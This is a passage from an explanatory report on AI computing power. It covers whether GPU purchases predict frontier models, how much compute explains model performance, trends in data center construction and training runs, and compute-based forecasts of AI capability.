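| High-Flyer | About 10,000 A100s, from 2021 | A trading tool or a hobby | Founded DeepSeek in 2023 and released V3 in 2024 | Missed signal |
| Meta | Target of about 350,000 H100s, January 2024 | An attempt to build AGI | Released Llama 3.1, but used about half its GPUs for recommendations in mid-2025 | Correct about intent, too high on capacity |
| Inflection AI | 22,000 H100s planned, June 2023 | A major new frontier lab | Trained a model near GPT-4's level, then lost most of its staff in March 2024 | Correct about intent, false alarm about a lasting competitor |
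| Voltage Park | About 24,000 H100s, October 2023 | A rental business | Still renting out H100s in 2025 | Correct |
| Andromeda | More than 4,000 GPUs by early 2024 | A shared cluster for start-ups | Became a broker of computing power | Correct |

Inflection and Voltage Park announced almost the same number of the same chip within a few months of each other, for opposite purposes. High-Flyer's A100s were equivalent to only about 3,200 H100s, less than a seventh of Voltage Park's, but they led to the most important new developer of the five. An observer could have told these buyers apart by each one's own statements, including High-Flyer's, but not by the number of chips.

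These cases don't show that buyers can generally be trusted. Liang, Zuckerberg and Suleyman each wanted to recruit researchers or raise money, and Voltage Park needed customers, so they all had good reasons to be open. Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt months before it did. A company evading export controls has even less reason to be candid.

### Why these cases can't give an error rate

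The five cases in the table can't show how often GPU purchases mislead people, because they were chosen for being well known, and they often became well known because of what happened after the purchase. People went back and studied High-Flyer's A100s because DeepSeek succeeded. If DeepSeek had failed quietly in 2024, no one would call the cluster a missed signal, and few would remember it.

The size of this bias depends on how much more often successful buyers become famous:

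odds among famous cases = true odds × (chance that a success becomes famous ÷ chance that another buyer does)

Imagine 100 large buyers, of whom 10 go on to train a leading model. Suppose 8 of those 10 become famous but only 4 of the other 90 do. A reader who knows just the 12 famous cases will think that two-thirds of large buyers train leading models, when the true share is one in ten.

Famous failures create a bias in the other direction. Inflection had a celebrated founder, more than a billion dollars and a dramatic end, so people use it as a warning. Smaller start-ups rarely come up in discussions of what GPU purchases mean. The survey of the chip shortage mentions many little-known companies that had signed three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million, mostly to build new models from scratch. Each had a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs. Many have probably changed their plans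 or closed.

A fair test would need a list of buyers drawn up before anyone knew how things would turn out. The same survey, *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, is a rough attempt at one. In August 2023 its author guessed who wanted H100s and how many:

| Possible buyers | H100s wanted |
|---|---|
| Large cloud companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle) | 30,000 each |
| CoreWeave, Lambda and other smaller clouds | 100,000 together |
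| Meta | 25,000, or 100,000 or more |
| OpenAI | 50,000 |
| Anthropic, Character, Helsing and Mistral | 10,000 each |
| Inflection | 22,000 |

With the higher figure for Meta, these add up to 432,000 chips. Cloud companies account for 220,000 of them, or just over half. An H100 in 2023 was therefore at least as likely to go to a company that rents out chips as to one that trains its own models, though this isn't apparent from the famous cases.

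Even this list couldn't give a reliable error rate. Its figures are guesses about what companies wanted, and the author warns that some chips are counted twice, once under a cloud company and once under its customer. The list also leaves out Chinese companies, so it would not have included High-Flyer.

Better data might not be enough either, because the answer depends on what counts as an error. Inflection's purchase was a reliable sign that it meant to train a leading model, but not that it would still be doing so a year later. A researcher would first have to define an error, then choose a minimum number of chips and follow every buyer above it for the same length of time. The reporting rule that the US government abandoned in January 2025 might have supplied a list of those buyers.

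## Does more computing power produce better models?

Expecting a large GPU purchase to lead to a strong model assumes, among other things, that training with more compute makes a model better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested this assumption on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They concluded that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier and matters much less below it. The direction of this result is probably right, but its size depends on doubtful estimates of the compute used to train a few of the best models.

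### How the study separates compute from efficiency

Mertens and colleagues used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute from the number of weights and training tokens, then fitted this equation:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log<sub>10</sub>(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

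The odds are a model's chance of answering correctly divided by its chance of answering wrongly, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so a model that scores 50% would reach about 69%.

The period effect measures the progress that all developers share, by comparing models from July 2024 to March 2025 with models from the first year of the sample that had the same compute. The developer effect measures how much better one company's models do than small developers' models from the same period with the same compute. This is the "secret sauce" of the title, and it could come from better data, private methods or good engineers. The remainder is specific to each model and includes any error in the data.

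An effect can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute factor = 10<sup>effect ÷ 0.79</sup>

The period effect was 0.69, which means that a developer at the end of the sample needed 7.5 times less compute than one at the start to reach the same score. Microsoft's models came out about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's only 2.3 times. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to establish whether those companies were more efficient than small developers.

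Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in performance, and the remainder accounts for 47%. This is partly because about 770 of the models in the sample are versions of 211 base models, and each version has the same recorded compute as its base. Compute can't explain why two versions of one model score differently, so those differences are counted in the remainder.

### Results at the frontier and below it

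The table breaks two changes in performance down into the parts of the equation. One is the change in the best model, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The other is the change in the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Source of the change in log-odds | Best model: score rises from 30% to 85% | Smallest model above 15%: score rises from 17% to 18% |
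|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer efficiency | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model-specific factors | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (parts may not add up because of rounding) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

According to the study, GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. That increase alone would imply a larger improvement than the one observed, but GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size. Mertens and colleagues also estimated that compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

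Those percentages depend on where the counting starts. The published coefficients reproduce both if it starts from a tiny model trained with about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. If it started from 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, the shares would be 62% and 84%. The 88% therefore doesn't mean that any developer with the same number of chips would have got 88% of the way to GPT-4.5.

Below the frontier, better methods mattered more than compute. Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. When the researchers included small developers, the compute needed to pass 15% fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. Some of these savings are less impressive than they look, because a small model can gain abilities from a large one. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and training the result to imitate the original. The study's compute figure for Minitron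 roughly matches the compute used in that last stage and leaves out the much larger amount used to train the original.

### Doubts about the compute figures

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took their figure of about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP from estimates on lifearchitect.ai, and acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. This one is probably too high. At 35% MFU and 16-bit precision, OpenAI's whole estimated fleet at the end of 2024 would have needed nearly a year to do that much work, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

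If the true figure were a tenth as large and nothing else in the equation changed, compute would still account for most of the improvement over Llama 2. But compute's share of GPT-4.5's performance would be about 79%, so the reported rise from 77% to 88% would almost disappear.

The researchers repeated their analysis without the lifearchitect.ai estimates and found that compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier. The best model in that version is DeepSeek V3, which scored 73%. However, their formula counts all of V3's weights for every training token, although V3 uses only a small part of them for each one, so V3's compute appears about 18 times larger than it was. With the lower figure, and the rest of the equation unchanged, compute would explain about a quarter of V3's improvement over Llama 2 instead of about four-fifths. The overcount probably also helps explain why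 DeepSeek ranked as the least efficient of the ten major developers.

Two of the best models of early 2025 support different conclusions. OpenAI seems to have reached 85% mainly by using far more compute, while DeepSeek reached 73% mainly by using its compute more efficiently.

The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the researchers had no data on how much compute they use when responding. When the researchers added the ten excluded models, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. Leading developers now rely heavily on reasoning, so the omission matters more in 2026 than it did for most of the period studied.

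### Correlation and cause

Even with perfect data, a regression like this couldn't fully separate the effect of compute from the effects of better researchers and training data, because a company that can afford an enormous training run can usually afford those too. The developer effect removes advantages that stay the same throughout the sample. But if a company improves its staff and training data while it is buying more chips, the estimated effect of compute will include some of the effect of those improvements.

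Experiments are better evidence that compute itself improves models. Researchers have trained models of the same design with increasing amounts of compute and found that errors fall along a predictable curve, called a scaling law. Mertens and colleagues based their equation on these findings. However, a scaling law describes the effect of compute when the training method stays fixed, and in practice developers also change their methods.

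GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5 despite its smaller training run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that different kinds of training turn compute into capability at different rates, with training for reasoning as the main example. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and gives better data as a likely reason.

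### Can developers with fewer chips keep up?

In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute could still compete with them. Such a developer might invent better methods, copy other people's, or train on the outputs of stronger models. Any of these closes the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger ones, because a method that makes everyone twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

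A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to invent methods that save compute. It also keeps training runs small, so risky experiments waste less money when they fail. DeepSeek's researchers have developed several widely admired techniques under these conditions.

Researchers need chips to test new methods, and experiments take up most of the R&D compute at the companies that have disclosed enough to tell. Epoch AI points out that Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, developed the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), scaling laws and reasoning models. Rich companies can also outbid others for staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

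Some methods also benefit developers with more chips more. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing a modern Transformer with an older design called an LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. These runs were billions of times smaller than a frontier training run, so it is uncertain how far the pattern continues.

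Rivals can learn a great deal just from knowing that something is possible. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, compared with a very speculative 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for o1. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months.

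A developer that copies the leaders still has to work out the details and then train a model, which may take another three months, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. The leaders can copy too, especially from developers that publish their methods. Copying also hasn't freed MiniMax and Z.ai from the cost of experiments.

Epoch AI considers **distillation** the most promising of the three. The industry now uses the term loosely to mean training a model on a stronger model's answers. It doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models, whereas MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, if Anthropic's accusation is correct and the exchanges were of typical length.

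The compute saved by distillation depends heavily on the test. The smallest model distilled from R1, with only 1.5 billion weights, scored 84% on a set of math problems, compared with R1's 97%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 34% to R1's 72%. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation could cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Leading developers can also limit the benefit by keeping their best models private.

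### How far behind they are

If efficiency improves at a steady rate, a rough formula gives the time a developer with less compute needs to match what the leaders can do today:

years behind = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found equals roughly 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI's best guess is ten times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

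A developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing power would be about two years behind if efficiency tripled every year, and one year behind if it rose tenfold every year. The actual delay seems to be shorter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best model with downloadable weights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. To make up a tenfold gap that quickly, efficiency would have to rise about 70-fold a year.

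The online essay *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a rate almost that high. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people believe used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could easily match such models with much less compute.

A simpler explanation for the short delay is that the gap in training compute is smaller than the gap in total compute. Epoch AI notes that Chinese and open-weight developers have not fallen very far behind in the size of their training runs. If the gap in training compute is threefold, efficiency would need to improve only about eightfold a year to explain a delay of 6 to 7 months. Distillation probably also shortens the delay.

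Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). That put Moonshot ahead of SpaceXAI, Meta and Google, which probably all have much more computing power. Anthropic had earlier accused both Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, so some of K3's ability may have depended on Anthropic's computing power.

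Seven weeks later, when Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of the index, Moonshot had slipped from third place among developers to fifth. Moonshot's success is good evidence that a company can briefly get close to the frontier with fewer chips, but no developer outside the largest American companies has yet led the index for long enough to suggest that compute doesn't matter.

### Fleet size and rank in 2026

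Even if models trained with more compute score higher, the companies with the most chips don't necessarily have the best models. The table ranks five developers by Epoch AI's central estimates of their chip fleets and by their best model's score on the Intelligence Index. It leaves out the Chinese companies because no comparable estimates of their fleets exist.

| Developer | Fleet, end of 2025 | Best model, July 17, 2026 | Best model, September 4, 2026 |
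|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | 2nd | 5th | 5th |
| Anthropic | 3rd | 1st | 1st |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 4th | 4th | 3rd |
| SpaceXAI | 5th | 3rd | 4th |

The rank correlation between fleet size and model quality was 0.1 in July and 0.2 in September, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. A company's rank by fleet size would therefore have been almost useless for predicting its rank by model quality.

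By November the two rankings matched much more closely. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place. If Google was third among the five companies, the correlation would be 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the order of Meta and SpaceXAI. Google's new model accounted for most of the change, and the fleet estimates stayed the same.

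With only five companies to compare, one release can change the answer completely, and releases are frequent. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted little more than three months, according to Epoch AI.

A model's ranking also depends on the test. In early July, users voting in Arena's text ranking put Google's best model seventh and OpenAI's tenth, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. The Intelligence Index had OpenAI well ahead of Google that month. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, but was behind it on the Intelligence Index.

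Scores also depend on how much compute a model uses to answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators should report results for a range of inference compute instead of a single score. In July, Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by one point on the Intelligence Index, but cost $2.75 per task to run, compared with $1.04 for Sol. A company can therefore move up the ranking by spending more on each answer, without training a larger model.

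The fleet sizes are a poor measure of the computing power used to train these models. They include chips that were serving users, don't account for differences in MFU, and date from months before most of the models came out and before SpaceXAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

Even if all five companies had used their fleets in the same way, fleet size might not have predicted their ranks. OpenAI's estimated fleet was only 2.8 times the size of SpaceXAI's. By Mertens and colleagues' equation, 2.8 times as much training compute would raise a score from 80% to about 85%. Differences in efficiency can easily outweigh that gain. After allowing for developer and release date, the study found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

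## How are chip purchases used to forecast future training runs?

The simplest forecasts assume that the largest clusters will keep growing as they have in the past. Pilz and colleagues surveyed about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trend lines to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They then extended the trends to June 2030.

| Property of the leading system | Growth per year | March 2025 (Colossus 1) | Projection for June 2030 |
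|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16-bit precision (FLOP per second) | 2.5× | 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Number of AI chips | 1.6× | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power, including cooling | 2.0× | 300 megawatts | 9 gigawatts |

The method is compound growth. For the hardware cost, over the five and a quarter years from March 2025 to June 2030, it gives:

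$7 billion × 1.9<sup>5.25</sup> ≈ $200 billion

Computing speed grew faster than the number of chips because chips also became about 1.6 times as fast every year. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which took two weeks to train. Colossus 1 could have done the same work in under two hours.

Pilz and colleagues also considered whether anyone could build the 2030 system. Its two million chips would be 1% to 27% of that year's production, depending on how fast the industry expands. The buildings would add about $90 billion to the cost, but large companies were already planning investments on that scale. Electricity looked like the hardest requirement to meet, because the system would need 9 gigawatts, which is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and far more than any industrial site uses.

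### The projection against the sites of late 2026

The study's interim projections can already be checked. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest site, had 1,246 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s.

| | Projection for June 2026 | Projection for June 2027 | Colossus 2, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100e) | 500,000 | 1 million | 1.475 million |
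| AI chips | 300,000 | 500,000 | About 580,000 |
| Power, including cooling | 600 megawatts | 1 gigawatt | 1.5 to 1.9 gigawatts |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | $25 billion | About $37 billion |

The last two figures for Colossus 2 are rough. They assume that cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50% to the IT power, and that hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt, the figure Epoch AI gave as typical in 2025. The projections count H100e at 16-bit precision instead of 8-bit, but this makes little difference for Nvidia's recent chips.

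Colossus 2 exceeded the June 2027 projection on all four measures, seven months early. One reason is that the trend lines include government supercomputers, which grew more slowly. The leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, they would have reached about 1.1 million H100e by late November, still well short of what SpaceX built.

The projection for 2030 is harder to judge. Reaching the study's figure of 20 million H100e by June 2030 would now take growth of only about 2.1 times a year. Power still looks like the main difficulty. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should have 2,263 megawatts of IT power when it is finished in 2028. With cooling, that is probably about 2.7 gigawatts, more than the 2 gigawatts Pilz and colleagues projected for June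 2028. But they projected 5 gigawatts for June 2029, and no site on Epoch's list is due to become that large, though a company could still start one in time.

### What construction sites reveal in advance

Developers rarely announce a training run before it ends, and many never disclose its size, but data centers are much harder to hide. Epoch found in November 2025 that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power. During that time, outsiders can read the permits and count the cooling units, and they usually have several more months before the first model trained there is released.

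OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is a likely example. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 250,000 H100 equivalents (roughly 100,000 GB200s) by December 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at a Texas site, and the model was available by September 2026. If that site was Abilene, outsiders could have seen about nine months before September that a run of that size was possible there, and could have watched the buildings go up even earlier.

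The notice was shorter at Colossus 1, where xAI installed the first 100,000 GPUs in 122 days. It is longer for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which Epoch has tracked since December 2024 and expects to begin operating around January 2028.

In June 2026 Epoch used its construction data to measure how quickly the record for the largest site was growing. The record rose from 80,000 H100e in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and different sites held it at different times. The trend line through these records grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. It is based on only ten data points, all of them estimates. When Epoch randomly varied them within their likely errors 1,000 times, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

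Epoch also forecast how large individual sites would become. The table compares its June forecasts for late November with its later estimates.

| Site | Forecast in June 2026 (H100e) | Estimate in late November 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 1.48 million |
| OpenAI's Abilene campus | 1.0 million | 1.02 million |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 1.0 million | 0.77 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 0.99 million | Less than 0.77 million |
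| Amazon's Indiana campus | 0.82 million | 0.82 million |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 0.74 million | 0.77 million |

Three of the six forecasts were within 5% of the later estimates, two sites were behind schedule, and Colossus 2 had grown more than Epoch expected. This is a good result, though the same researchers made the forecasts and the later estimates, so an error in their method could affect both.

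Epoch had expected the record to stay near 1.1 million H100e, and so fall below the trend, until larger sites opened in the second half of 2027. But Colossus 2 grew more than expected and was almost exactly on the trend line in late November. Construction data had not included an expansion that Musk announced only in September.

Forecasts made further ahead have been more accurate about size than about dates. In November 2025 Epoch predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, which was very close. But it expected the site to pass a gigawatt of total power in February, and that probably happened around June. Meta's Prometheus was due to pass a gigawatt in May and probably had not done so by late November. Epoch has also moved its completion date for Fairwater Wisconsin from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

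### From the largest site to the largest run

Epoch estimated in the same November 2025 article that, if training runs kept growing as they had, the largest run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100e. For 90 days at 35% MFU and 16-bit precision, that would give:

(2.5 × 10<sup>6</sup>) × (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP

This is about 13 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, and about ten times the computing power used to train GPT-6 Astra if OpenAI used roughly 100,000 GB200s for that run. A tenfold increase by late 2027 is possible but would be very fast.

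According to Epoch's June forecasts, only two sites would be large enough for such a run around that time. QTS Cedar Rapids should reach 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, and Hyperion should reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Cedar Rapids is already behind schedule, and Epoch listed no user for it. Whoever uses either site would also have to devote most of its capacity to a single model.

Construction data are therefore most useful for ruling out training runs above a certain size. If nobody is building a site for 10 million H100e, nobody will train a model on that many chips at one site next year. A developer could get around this limit by connecting several sites. According to Pilz and colleagues, Google reportedly did so for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. But Epoch wrote in June 2026 that connecting campuses was still uncommon and that developers had demonstrated it only below frontier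 scale. If it becomes common, forecasters will need to add up the capacity of a developer's well-connected sites instead of looking for the largest one.

### How many models will pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP?

Regulators often care more about how many models exceed a fixed compute threshold than about the size of the largest run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will be trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The first such model in its data was Grok 3, in February 2025.

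The projection starts with the cost of the largest cluster each year. Epoch converts this into training compute using the expected price and speed of chips, an MFU of 20% to 60%, and a training time that starts at 100 days and slowly increases. It then assumes that the year's other models will be smaller than the largest one in roughly the same proportions as between 2010 and 2024, and counts how many models exceed the threshold.

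Epoch did this for three scenarios. In the table, a model is "near the largest" if its training uses more than a tenth of the compute used by the year's largest run.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Notable new models in 2030 | Models near the largest in 2030 | Total above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by start of 2027 | Total above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
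| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

The median scenario assumes the compute for the largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year until 2030. Epoch first tried a $300 billion cluster for that scenario and a $2 trillion cluster for the aggressive one, but reduced both because training all the projected models would have needed too much electricity. The aggressive scenario would still need about 700 gigawatts in 2030, when Epoch expected all the world's AI data centers to have only about 100 gigawatts.

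The total number of training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP rises quickly because the threshold stays the same while clusters grow. A run of that size needs about 37,000 H100s for 90 days at 35% MFU. In theory, Colossus 2 could do 40 such runs at once.

By late 2026, the conservative scenario's investment estimate already looked too low. The hardware at Colossus 2 probably cost more than the $30 billion that the scenario allows for the largest cluster in 2030. The scenario's count of models could still be right, because SpaceX rents part of the site to others and may not devote all the rest to one training run.

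The counts are hard to check because leading developers now publish little about their training compute. The totals also depend on which models are counted. Epoch includes only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used, highly cited or the best at some task. It counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted every such version separately would reach a much higher total.

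### The limit set by the world's chip supply

A developer can increase its computing power faster than the world does only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI explained in May 2026 why this can't continue for long. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. If both rates continue, a developer's share changes as follows:

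future share = current share × (developer's growth ÷ world's growth)<sup>years</sup>

Suppose two developers together have 20% of the world's AI compute and both grow like OpenAI. After two and a half years they would have:

20% × (4 ÷ 3)<sup>2.5</sup> ≈ 41%

After five years they would have 84% of the world's compute, and about seven months later they would need every AI chip in the world. They would reach that limit sooner if other developers grew just as fast. The five leading developers probably used about 38% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and at the same rates they would reach 80% in about two years and seven months.

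Well before then, either the leading developers' growth has to slow to the world's rate or the world has to produce chips much faster. Epoch calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would require more than doubling the world's investment in AI chips and data centers every year, even as chips provide more computing power per dollar. If that investment is about $1 trillion in 2027, three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

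The five hyperscalers' investment is already straining their finances. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that it was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year.

Progress would continue even if growth slowed. Companies that kept investing the same amount each year would still add chips, and each generation would be better than the last. But anyone who extends OpenAI's past growth to 2030 is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the chip industry or the world economy will soon change enormously.

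### Four growth rates that are easy to confuse

Headlines about AI compute "doubling" can refer to quite different things.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to double | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 6× |
| World's total stock, in 2025 | About 3× | 7 to 8 months | 9× |
| OpenAI's fleet, in 2024 and 2025 | About 4× | 6 months | 16× |
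| Compute used for the largest training run, long-term trend | 4× to 5× | 5 to 6 months | 16× to 25× |

**Sales.** The first rate comes from an estimate that Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published for Epoch AI in October 2026. Sales had grown much faster in 2023, by about six times. Epoch AI found some signs that growth had slowed further since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant. They may reflect a pause before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had not contributed to its sales by July. Google's suppliers showed no such pause. The total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

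Sales add to the stock of AI chips, so the stock can grow at a different rate from sales for a while. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of which chipmakers had sold that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they will add about 33 million in 2026, and the stock will grow 2.7-fold to 53 million. In 2027 it would grow 2.6-fold. Its growth rate would gradually approach that of sales, so the tripling of 2025 probably won't last unless sales grow faster.

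If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, developers will reach the limit on their share sooner. Two developers that together hold 20% of the world's computing power and grow fourfold a year would double their share in a year and a half and need every chip in less than three and a half years. But OpenAI's growth may be slowing. It expected to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch notes that 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean its power capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. With more efficient chips, its computing power might then grow about 3.3-fold a year. That is a third faster than the world's 2.5-fold growth, so its share would still double in about two and a half years.

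Training runs have grown faster than the clusters they run on, partly because developers let them run for longer. Pilz and colleagues found that the length of the largest runs grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. If that continued, a run in 2030 would last 16 months, which is probably impractical because a competitor that started later could use better chips and methods. Developers can also increase a run's compute by giving it a larger share of their chips or using lower-precision numbers, but both methods have limits.

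If the compute used in the largest training run grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in mid-2025, it would reach about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in mid-2030. The leading supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues projected for that date would take about two years to complete such a run at 40% MFU and 16-bit precision. To finish in a few months, a developer would need a much larger cluster, or several of that size connected together.

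## How are compute trends turned into forecasts of AI capability?

Knowing that someone may train a model with 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2030 isn't enough to predict what the model could do. A forecaster also has to estimate how much compute a given ability requires, and how quickly better methods will reduce that amount. Most forecasts combine the growth in hardware and in methods into one quantity:

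effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If developers use four times as much compute as a year ago, and their methods need a third as much for the same result, effective compute has grown twelvefold. Forecasters predict that a milestone will arrive when effective compute reaches the level they think it requires.

### Biological anchors

The best-known early forecast of this kind was in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra had no human-level AI to measure, so she used biology to make several guesses about how much compute training one would take. Some started from the computing power of the human brain, and one from all the computation animals' brains had done during evolution. She averaged the guesses, giving more weight to the more plausible ones, and worked out when developers could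 afford that much compute.

Ajeya Cotra's median date for human-level AI was in the early 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and his median was 2043. Both dates now look late to most forecasters. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but later data from Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold.

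A simplified calculation shows how much that matters. The largest training run in 2020 used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and the averaged requirement was about twelve factors of ten higher. The time needed to close the gap is:

years = 12 ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(yearly growth in effective compute)

This takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth, until 2042, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth, until 2032. John Crox, who reviewed Davidson's model in 2025, reran it with Epoch's figures, and the median moved to 2030.

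Algorithmic progress accounts for most of the error. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that methods became about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 3.0. Correcting only that number in the calculation above would move the date from 2042 to 2033.

Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimize for a goal nobody has reached. Later research found that the rate of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching the 2012 model was an easy one. Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research" into this part of the forecast.

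Her method has proved more accurate than the date she predicted. Models improved mainly as developers used more effective compute, and her forecast of spending was close. But the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had argued that its range of possible dates was too narrow because it used single values for uncertain quantities such as algorithmic efficiency.

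### Time horizons

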